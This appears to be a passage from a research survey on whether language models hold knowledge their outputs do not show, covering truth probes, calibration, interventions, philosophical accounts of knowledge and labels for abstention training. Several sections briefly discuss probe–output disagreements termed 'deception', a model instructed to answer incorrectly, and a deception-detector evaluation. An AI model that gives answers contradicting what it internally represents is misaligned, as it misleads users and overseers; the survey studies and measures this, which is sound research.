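Some probes also stop working when the inputs change. Levinstein and Herrmann found that an early truth probe failed on negated versions of its training statements. Such a failure may mean only that the probe learned the wrong pattern. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) therefore trains new probes on the altered inputs. If the new probes also can't separate true statements from false ones, the problem is more likely in the model's representation.

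### Confabulation, heterogeneity and "deception"

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the cases in which a probe and a model's output disagree. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are weak models by current standards, and three question sets. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, SciQ has science questions, and CREAK has true and false statements. For the output, they compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. The probe was linear and read the last layer. They also tried a weighted average of the two. The accuracies, in percent, were:

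| Question set | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe | GPT-J combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was always ahead. Some researchers had described such results as evidence that models "lie", so Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three types:

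- **Confabulation:** the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the output and the probe do better on different groups of questions.
- **"Deception":** the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier work and don't mean that the model intends to mislead anyone.

Only the "deception" cases fit the idea that the model has a clear right answer internally but gives a different one. These cases were rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on questions where it was unsure.

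In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model's output gives the wrong answer a probability of 90% every time. A probe gives the right answer a probability of 52% on 55 of the questions and 48% on the other 45. The probe gets 55 questions right and the output gets none, but all of the probe's estimates are close to 50%. Its lead comes from giving near-even probabilities where the output was overconfident, and is not evidence that the activations contain 55 right answers.

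The score that combines the probe with the model's output is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a probe measures what a model really knows. On SciQ, adding GPT-J's output raised accuracy by almost two percentage points over the probe alone, so the output must contain information that the probe missed.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question-and-answer pairs and compared its answers with the probe on the original model. The fine-tuned model was more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, while the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because fine-tuning can change the whole model, while a linear probe learns only one weight per activation. But it shows that a probe's lead over the model's output can disappear once the output is also trained on labels.

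On CREAK, the accuracy of both models' outputs was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably help. They didn't test whether the models favored one of the two replies, which can also bring accuracy down to 50%.

### A good ranking with a bad cut-off

In the study by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3 0.6B went wrong by favoring one reply, answering YES to all 1,200 logic questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.964, but the logit margin between YES and NO already had an AUROC of 0.887.

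Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.1 and 3.2, and two invalid ones have margins of 3.0 and 1.8. Every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES to all four and is right about two. But both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the AUROC is 1, and a cut-off of 3.1 would make every answer right. Adding the same number to every margin never changes the AUROC, although it can change every answer.

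The real margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues chose that value using labeled conclusions, but they got the same 81% without labels for individual questions by using the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. They concluded that the threshold was wrong, not that the knowledge was hidden.

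Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUROC barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893). Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90%, so reasoning probably did more than move the cut-off.

The probe's AUROC of 0.964 also needs a control, because an altered conclusion might sound odd even to someone who hasn't read the premises. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a new probe, which still reached 0.817, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion used the same words in different roles, where the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

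### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to work out why a model's answers are uninformative. They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different cut-off |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

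Only the concealed regime fits the usual idea of hidden knowledge, because the model has computed the verdict but its output scores don't reflect it. "Absent" means a linear probe finds nothing beyond what the output shows, though a more complex classifier might.

Real cases can be mixtures. For Qwen3 0.6B, the margin covers 83% of the distance between chance (0.5) and the probe's score. Most of the failure is therefore miscalibration, but the remaining gap is too large to be noise. In larger models, it was much smaller:

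| Qwen3 model | Margin | Probe | Gap (from unrounded scores) | Pairs misranked by the margin | Pairs misranked by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| 4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The last two columns show 1 minus each AUROC, which is the share of valid–invalid pairs ranked in the wrong order. The decline looks smaller in these columns because at 8B the probe still misranks only about half as many pairs as the margin does. The gap shrank partly because the problems had become easy for the larger models, and harder problems might widen it again.

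The probe can also correct some of the larger models' mistakes. It was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged. But its overall accuracy was 95.0%, against the model's 93.2%, so it must have been wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model got right.

Villuri and colleagues built a second task to rule out clues in the candidate answer. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model must classify a proposed final position as correct or incorrect. Every wrong position is the right answer to another problem with the same number of moves. A probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500, no better than chance.

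The 0.6B model again always answered YES. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to the chance level of 0.5. This shows that a probe trained on 1,600 examples doesn't automatically find "knowledge" where the model can't do the task.

On grid problems with two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the margin accounts for only 43% of the probe's gain over chance. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. That holds for their logic problems, but these short grid problems look more like concealment.

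In their other control, they had models write the conclusions themselves and trained probes to predict whether each one was correct. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When they labeled answers by matching keywords, this classifier did slightly better than the probes (0.870 against 0.856). With stricter labels from two language-model judges, its lead was much larger for the 4B model (0.947 against 0.818). The models often failed by writing fragments, which any reader could notice. A probe that predicts the correctness of written answers is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless it beats a classifier that reads only the text.

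### How far the objection reaches *Inside-Out*

A misplaced cut-off can't explain the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because K only compares candidate answers to the same question. If two candidates have scores m₁ and m₂ and a bias adds c to both, the difference between them is

(m₁ + c) − (m₂ + c) = m₁ − m₂,

so their order stays the same. This is true even if the bias varies from question to question.

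Gekhman and colleagues had also, in effect, already tested the margin, because P(True) ranks candidates in the same order as the margin does, and the probe outperformed P(True) in every comparison. Rounding could make a small difference, since the margin might have separated candidates whose rounded P(True) scores tied, such as "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group".

The main finding of Villuri and colleagues therefore doesn't explain away the average gap of 40%. The studies also use different tasks. A logic problem supplies all the premises, while a question about who wrote a book requires the model to recall a fact. We can't tell from the success of a model's output on logic problems how well it will do on recall questions.

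The choice of labels in the prompt is more open to doubt. For P(True), Gekhman and colleagues asked the model to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues found that letter labels can cause a failure that changing the cut-off can't fix. When "B" meant that a conclusion was supported and "A" that it wasn't, the margin for Qwen3 4B had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The model separated valid conclusions from invalid ones almost perfectly but attached the verdicts to the wrong letters. A complete reversal is unlikely in *Inside-Out*, where P(True) was the best external score, but a milder version could have lowered P(True)'s performance.

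The probe also had an advantage over the three external scores because it alone was trained on labeled questions of the same four types as the test questions. For its training data, Gekhman and colleagues kept a right answer only if it matched the reference answer word for word, so the probe could have learned to prefer answers worded like the references.

Such a preference would help on the 56% of test questions where the only right candidate was a reference answer that the researchers had added. It would raise K even if the model knew nothing about the fact. It is unclear how much this matters, because the prompt asked for a bare name, so many wrong candidates probably looked similar. The probe can't simply have learned which answers the model finds likely, because ranking by answer probability did worse and the probe's top-ranked answer was sometimes one that the model never produced.

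Training other scores on the same labeled pairs and comparing their K with the probe's would decide the matter. One score would use only the model's output probabilities, including margins from several prompts that use both words and letters, in both orders. If it matched the probe, the knowledge would not be hidden, because the output would already contain it. Another score would use only the text of the question and the candidate. If this score matched the probe, the probe might have learned only what right answers look like. If the probe clearly beat both scores, that would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

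The text-only score must not depend on knowledge of the facts. Ashuach and colleagues used other models' hidden states as a control for predicting success, but that control wouldn't work here because another model may know who wrote the book. Invented facts like those of Davidson and colleagues would avoid this problem, since only a model trained on them could know them.

A somewhat better output score might close Llama 3 8B's gap of 14%, but Gemma 2 9B's gap of 57% would be much harder to close.

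### False answers that look like memories

Even a probe that passes these controls might detect recall rather than truth, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues. Barack Obama often appears with Chicago in training data. This association can help a model complete a sentence about where he studied, but it can also lead the model to write that he was born in Chicago.

The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 such sentences. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked later positions from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

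A probe on Llama's final hidden state separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. For Mistral, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The probability of the answer separated right answers from associated errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 for Llama and 0.46 for Mistral.

Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. They made up about 29% of Llama's errors on the most popular subjects but only about 1% on the least popular. If researchers use this kind of probe to decide which questions to label as known, it will tend to include questions where the model recalls something false about a famous person.

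The researchers also tried to train Llama to decline questions that it would get wrong. It declined 82% of new questions of the same type after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors. This is what we would expect if associated errors share no internal feature that distinguishes them from right answers.

Right answers and associated errors are similar partly because of how the errors were sorted. The researchers acknowledge that they selected associated errors for depending on the subject, as right answers usually do. They therefore also corrupted hidden states that had played no part in the sorting, at the subject's name and at the last position. This had similar effects on right answers and associated errors.

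The probes still did better than chance on associated errors. They also judged only the one answer the model gave to each question, whereas K would compare "Honolulu" with "Chicago". An answer probe might rank the right city higher even if both cities are linked to Obama. Tan and colleagues' answer probes reached 0.75 to 0.86 on errors that a model repeated in every sample. This suggests that some stable errors do differ internally from correct answers, although Tan and colleagues selected their errors differently.

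Ashuach and colleagues reply that it was premature to deny that models have private information about their own correctness. But they attribute the small advantage of a model's own hidden states over other models' to memory retrieval, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* also reports that hidden states reflect memory retrieval. If only one of two models recalls anything about a subject, that model is more likely to be right, and a probe can predict this without detecting truth. Both findings can therefore be correct. A sharper test would repeat the comparison using only associated errors as the wrong answers.

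### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can also find accurate information that plays no part in the model's answer. Suppose two activations, x and y, always rise and fall together, but the answer depends only on x. A probe can predict the answer perfectly from y, even though changing y has no effect on the answer. To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

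Whether a probe passes an intervention test can depend on how researchers fit it. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary linear regression found directions that predicted the target quantity but failed the test. Directions found with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, mostly passed when the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by how well the interventions worked. A failed intervention may therefore mean that the probe found the wrong direction, not that the model ignores the information.

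Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to judge factual statements incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each feature aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's True/False margin responded to that feature. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common.

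Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, the difference was smaller (12% against 8.5%). The model used some of the features the probe relied on, but a feature's weight in the probe poorly predicted its effect on the answer.

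The changes didn't make the model more truthful. In a check on 800 statements, the intervention switched 86 answers from True to False and only four from False to True. It mostly moved the margin in one direction, much like the bias in Qwen3 0.6B.

An intervention can also be a poor test of whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, gave Minerva 7B, a model trained on Italian and English, prompts that contained a false claim. A truth probe was 77% accurate, but removing its direction from the activations never restored the right answer. They conclude that the model doesn't use this direction to produce its answers. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because there is no reason to expect that removing a signal about truth would make a model more truthful.

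A different intervention in the same study is more informative. Davide and Collovà removed the direction linked to the false word and got the right answer in 11 of 25 cases, while removing a random direction never produced the right answer. The model probably had some of the right answers available, because blocking a false answer doesn't supply the right one. The evidence comes from one model and very few cases.

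Using the information a probe finds to correct a model is harder still. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model flagged only 65 of 144 hazards. The best intervention corrected 19 of the model's 79 misses but made it miss four of the 65 hazards it had flagged.

The researchers report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its behavior. This seems to be the difference between the probe's AUROC and the 45% of hazards that the model flagged. An AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but the share of hazards flagged does. If the model's output scores rank the cases well, a lower cut-off would catch more of the hazards without any change to the activations, though it would also produce more false alarms.

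## What theories of knowledge require

Interventions can show whether a model uses the information a probe finds, but not whether a model has to use an answer to know it, because that depends on what knowledge is.

The traditional definition is that knowledge is justified true belief. A person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good grounds for believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), nearly all contemporary philosophers who study knowledge think this isn't enough. Bertrand Russell gave the example of someone who looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to show the right time. Their belief about the time is true and they have good grounds for it, but they are right by luck. No amended definition has won wide acceptance.

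Most theories of knowledge require that what a person knows is true and that the person isn't right merely by luck. Sampling agreement and verbalized confidence can't establish knowledge alone, because both can be high when the answer is wrong. A correct greedy answer may be lucky, and sampling many answers doesn't fully rule out luck. For example, a model that guesses "actor" as everyone's occupation is right in every sample about an actor, but it would have given the same answer about a journalist.

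### Five definitions and their tests

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model could meet, and proposed ways to test them. They count a model as believing a statement if its confidence in the statement is high compared with the alternatives. They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, who rated informal versions of the definitions from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

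| Definition | Condition for a model to know a statement | Proposed test | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | It is true, and the model believes it and everything it implies, and nothing that contradicts it | Ask about the statement and its consequences | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | It is true, and the model believes it and has a justification | Check confidence, then find a source in the training data or sound reasoning | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
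| Knowledge as basic | It is in the model's "knowledge bank" | None recommended | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | It is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | Trace the answer to data that the model can recognize as reliable | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | The model probably has true beliefs about it and its relevant consequences | Ask about a sample of relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

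Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses to show how the definitions differ. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. Those last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals under the true-belief definition. It does know this under the justified version, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation when the researchers asked for one. It also passes the predictive test, because its claim that mammals don't lay eggs is usually right.

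The true-belief definition is too strict here. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs. Nobody believes everything that follows from what they know. For example, people who know the axioms of arithmetic don't believe every theorem.

The justification test may be too easy, since a model can write a correct explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. A justified belief should also respond sensibly to evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models were confident and accurate when the prompt contained true evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence and became less confident when the evidence was irrelevant.

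The virtue definition did best in the survey overall. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares knowledge to an archer's shot that hits the target because of the archer's skill. If one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back, the shot was skillful and successful, but it didn't succeed because of the skill. Under this definition, a test of a language model would have to show that the answer came from recall rather than a guess. None of the five basic tests shows this directly.

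The survey is weak evidence for the formal definitions, because people didn't rate them. Its version of true belief left out the requirement about consequences, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" misled people about the predictive accuracy definition. The rejection of the "knowledge bank" is also little evidence about the view of the philosopher Timothy Williamson, whom Fierro and colleagues cite for that definition. Williamson holds that knowledge has no simpler components, but he also holds that people can know only what is true, and the formal condition doesn't mention truth. The survey included only about 38 computer scientists, so the gap between 36% and 31% amounts to two people.

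Philosophers and computer scientists differed more on whether language models know anything at present. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes.

### The unconfident examinee

Four of the five definitions require belief, but a case Colin Radford published in 1966 suggests that a person may know something without believing it. A student who is sure he knows no English history has to answer questions about it. He correctly gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died and gets many other answers right, although he feels he is guessing. Radford argued that the student knows the date but doesn't believe it, because so many right answers can't all be luck, and the student must have learned the dates and never forgotten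 them.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested whether people without philosophical training think someone can know a fact without believing it. In one of their stories, Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death many times but panics in the last minute of an exam. Nothing comes to her, so she decides to guess and writes "1603". Of 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, 37% said yes. Across five such stories, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief.

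To explain this, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel draw on Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity to get something right, while believing is a tendency to act and think accordingly. Someone can have the capacity to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Kate has the date stored and available, even though she doesn't consistently rely on it.

If Kate knows the date, self-report can't be a necessary condition for knowledge. A model that gives the right answer in 28 of 30 samples but states a confidence of 20% could know the answer even though its self-report is wrong. But the case supports probes less than it may seem to, because Kate writes down the right answer, while a model that never produces "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples is more like a student who leaves the question blank.

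Right answers given with low confidence aren't always knowledge either. In ConfidenceBench, strong models stated low confidence about facts they couldn't have learned, but often guessed them correctly. Unlike these models, Kate had learned the answer. Neither the answer nor the stated confidence shows whether a model learned a fact, so a researcher would also have to check whether the fact was in the training data.

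Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion, that Kate doesn't know the date because she doesn't believe it. She couldn't tell a friend that the date is right, or rely on it for anything important. This reading fits Edward Craig's proposal that we use the concept of knowledge to pick out reliable informants. Someone who asks Kate gets the right date with a warning that it is a guess, so they have little reason to trust it. On this reading, the self-report view is right to require both a correct answer and a report that people can rely on.

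Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue that Kate both knows and believes. They distinguish conscious thought from dispositional belief, which is information available to the mind even when the person isn't thinking about it. People still believe that 7 + 5 = 12 when they are asleep. Kate's panic keeps her belief from showing, just as careful packaging keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

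When Rose and Schaffer asked the same people whether Kate knew the date and whether she believed it, 18 of 35 said that she knew it but didn't believe it. They then specified that Kate could count as believing the date if it was stored in her mind, whether or not she could recall it. With this wording, 28 of 46 people said that she both knew and believed it, and only nine said that she knew it without believing it. Part of this reversal comes from the wording, because stored information is close to what Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel mean by knowledge. But if Rose and Schaffer are right about belief, low stated confidence doesn't show that a belief is missing.

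### When an internal state counts as a belief

If a belief doesn't have to come with confidence, researchers need another way to find it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking at a model's internal states, partly because the usual methods for people don't work on models. Researchers can give people a reason to state what they really think by paying them more for accurate probability estimates, but they can't pay a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for an internal state to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

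Accuracy means that the beliefs read from the model's internal state are mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. A successful answer probe meets this condition, but it might be detecting one of the many other properties that coincide with truth on a typical test set, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

Coherence means that a model's beliefs are roughly consistent with one another and don't change when a statement is reworded. Herrmann and Levinstein retested Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes on common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The answer probe in *Inside-Out* has a similar weakness on the Volvo B58 question. It scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465 and "Volvo" at 0.080, but a coherent degree of belief would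 have been about the same for both names.

Uniformity means that the same method can read beliefs about different subjects. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four types of question, so its success doesn't show uniformity. When Mahaut and colleagues applied truth probes to a new set of facts, the probes lost accuracy but stayed above chance, which is partial support. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition. A model could track the truth differently in each subject, but researchers would then have trouble reading its beliefs about new subjects.

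Use means that the model relies on the state when it produces its output, as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy walk. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, it should give worse advice. Even an accurate probe can't establish that the model uses the state without an intervention, and the interventions so far have had mixed results.

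The use condition is hardest to meet in the most striking cases of hidden knowledge. If a model never gives the answer that the probe ranks first, it apparently doesn't use that information when answering. Herrmann and Levinstein require only that the model tends to use such states, so one failure doesn't rule out a belief, just as Kate's panic doesn't rule out hers. But to attribute a belief to the model, researchers would have to show that it uses the same kind of state successfully on other questions.

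Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs from behavior alone. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide evidence that researchers can do so for stronger models. Smolin and Wilder test the view that a system has beliefs if observers can predict its behavior well enough by assuming that it acts rationally on those beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder gave models 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in three areas. In one area, each case described a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They used some of a model's responses to estimate a single degree of belief for each case, and predicted the other responses from that number. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the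 time. Stated probabilities were also fairly good measures of the underlying belief.

Less capable models were much less predictable. This fits the results of Ghosh and colleagues, who found that small Qwen2.5 models' confidence ratings in three formats were nearly unrelated to one another. But Smolin and Wilder's prompts supplied the evidence for each case, so their results may not apply to remembered facts. A consistent belief can also be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which also defines belief by how well it predicts behavior, warns that models' beliefs change with context far more than those of people or animals. A belief found with one set of prompts may therefore not carry over to another.

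### Competence and performance

Defenders of hidden knowledge can also appeal to the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite competence because of anxiety.

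Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence: irrelevant task demands, too little computation, and interference from another process in the network. For example, researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produces better results, and Millière and Rathkopf conclude that judging sentences explicitly is an extra demand, separate from the ability to track grammar. Too little computation could explain why some models recall a fact only after reasoning.

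Without limits, this distinction could excuse any error. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) therefore accepts an excuse only if it explains the failure better than a lack of the ability would. Millière and Rathkopf add that the obstacle blamed for the failure must make performance worse and be conceptually independent of the ability. Researchers can test the obstacle's effect by removing it.

The help a test gives also mustn't supply knowledge the model lacks. A model given the first token of an answer may guess the rest, so Sok and colleagues needed a control for guessing. Comparing facts the model has encoded with facts it hasn't is also useful. Calderon and colleagues did this and found that reasoning helped much more with the encoded facts.

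It is harder to decide whether recall is independent of knowledge. If knowledge is stored information, recalling it is a separate step, and a model can know who makes the Volvo B58 but fail to name the maker. If knowledge is the ability to give the right answer, a model that can't recall the maker doesn't know it. Researchers have to choose between these views before they can call a failed recall a performance error.

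Papers also disagree about where a model's competence lies. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) places it in the probabilities that a model assigns to text, and treats the model's answers to prompts as performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) links competence to internal states instead, because tests of internal states scored higher than tests based on probabilities, which scored higher than explicit judgments. But a higher score doesn't prove that a test measures competence better, because a classifier trained on internal states can learn some of the task from its labels.

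People may also judge models more harshly than they judge each other. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against ignoring human mistakes while expecting near-perfect performance from models. We excuse Kate because the story says she studied and because people often remember things once they calm down. Similar evidence for a model would be that the fact was in its training data and that it gives the answer under easier conditions.

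### Which theories support which tests

Two more theories help explain the appeal of behavioral tests. Some philosophers think knowledge has a "lightweight" sense that requires only true belief. If a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it seems enough to count those who answer "Vienna". Greedy correctness similarly checks only whether the model's greedy answer is right. Reliabilism is stricter, because it also requires that the belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. This supports sampling accuracy and, less directly, a trained knowledge head.

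| Test | Supporting theory | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy correctness | Lightweight knowledge | Whether the answer was lucky |
| Sampling accuracy | Reliabilism | Why the answers are right |
| Sampling agreement | Theories that require coherent beliefs | Truth |
| Verbalized confidence | Theories on which knowing requires being sure | Truth, and knowledge that the model doesn't report |
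| P(True) | Belief as a disposition to accept a statement | Truth, and whether the model can produce the answer |
| Trained knowledge head | Reliabilism, applied to types of question | Whether the model has learned this fact |
| Answer probe | Knowledge as stored information | Whether the model uses the information |

The theories only partly support these tests and don't specify how to run them. Reliabilism, for example, doesn't determine which process has to be reliable. In the Halvensund example, the knowledge head's 0.35 and the sampling accuracy of 0.53 both estimate reliability, but the first estimates it for a type of question and the second for a single question. A researcher also has to decide which prompts to include.

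The theories also don't provide a cut-off, and some philosophers think the cut-off depends on what is at stake. Jason Stanley describes a woman who was at her bank on a Saturday two weeks ago and says she knows it will be open this Saturday. If she has a large bill to pay and needs to deposit a check by then, the same evidence no longer seems enough. On this view, a model that is right in 80% of samples might know the answer to a quiz question but not to an equally difficult question about a drug dose. Other philosophers reject the idea that stakes can change what someone knows, but they don't offer a single number for both questions.

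## Which test should supply the labels

Before training a model to say "I don't know", researchers must label each question as known or unknown. To do this, they have to choose a test and a cut-off, and theories of knowledge don't settle on either.

One view is that the right choice depends on what the labels are for. On the Volvo B58 question, for example, the answer probe ranked the right answers first, but the model almost never gives them. A company whose customers ask about buses should therefore treat the question as unknown, but a researcher studying what the model learned in training has reason to treat it as known. Both choices are correct for their purposes, and a single label would mislead at least one of the two users.

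The opposing view is that results can't be compared without one standard. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) both report a "truthful rate", the share of questions that a model either answers correctly or declines when the label is unknown. But Cheng and colleagues count a question as known only if all ten sampled answers are right, while Song and colleagues require seven out of ten, so the two rates measure different things. If researchers can choose any standard, they can improve a result by changing the standard instead of the model.

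This objection is a good reason to share measurements, but not to impose one verdict. If researchers publish the share of right answers for each question, along with the prompt, temperature and number of samples, anyone can apply their own cut-off. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) released such a dataset. For three models and more than 600,000 questions, it records one greedy answer and 20 sampled ones, with grades for correctness and agreement.

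A shared set of labels can also be wrong. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that some labels looked doubtful in a common abstention benchmark that includes questions from two older datasets, KUQ and SQuAD 2.0. These made up 17.2% of the labels for the KUQ questions and 11.1% for the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Models were supposed to decline some open-ended KUQ questions that a good model should discuss.

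### When answering is worth the risk

For a system that has to decide whether to answer, the cost of errors determines the cut-off. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and passing scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c.

Answering beats passing when this is above zero, which means

p > c/(1 + c).

If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples and c = 1, it should answer, because the cut-off is 0.5 and answering gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If c = 2, the model should pass even though its knowledge is the same, because the cut-off is now 0.67 and answering loses 0.2 points on average (0.6 − 0.8).

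Greedy labels are too coarse for this rule. If the right answer is a single token with a probability of 60%, greedy decoding gets it right and the question counts as known, just like one the model gets right 99% of the time. When c = 2, a system that answers every known question would answer both, although it should decline the one at 60%. Greedy labels can also lead a system to decline questions it should answer. The opera question from earlier is labeled unknown, although its right answer has a probability of 45%. When c = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.33, so a system that samples its answers should answer it.

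The one advantage of greedy labels is that they give the outcome with certainty if a product uses greedy decoding and a user enters exactly the tested prompt. But users word their questions in many ways, and most of their questions won't be in the test.

The rule also gives the penalty for a wrong answer that would justify a given cut-off τ, which is c = τ/(1 − τ). Kadavath and colleagues' usual cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to c = 1, and Song and colleagues' 0.7 to c = 2.3. Taken literally, Cheng and colleagues' cut-off of 1.0 fits no finite penalty, though ten samples are too few to show that a model is always right.

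Passing may also gain or lose points. If a pass scores s points, the cut-off becomes (c + s)/(1 + c). With c = 2, a pass that sends the question to an expert and gains 0.5 points raises the cut-off to 0.83. A pass that annoys the user and loses 0.2 points lowers it to 0.6.

### Where abstention training gets its labels

The simplest approach is to grade one answer per question. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference answer. They then trained the model on the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

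Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Alignment for Honesty* that such labels are a substitute. They "approximate the model's internal knowledge through the accuracy of its responses" because they can't observe the knowledge itself. One of their methods labels questions without a cut-off. If nine of ten sampled answers are right, the training data contains the question nine times with a right answer and once with an admission of ignorance. But they tested the trained model with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable reply and so in effect brings back a cut-off.

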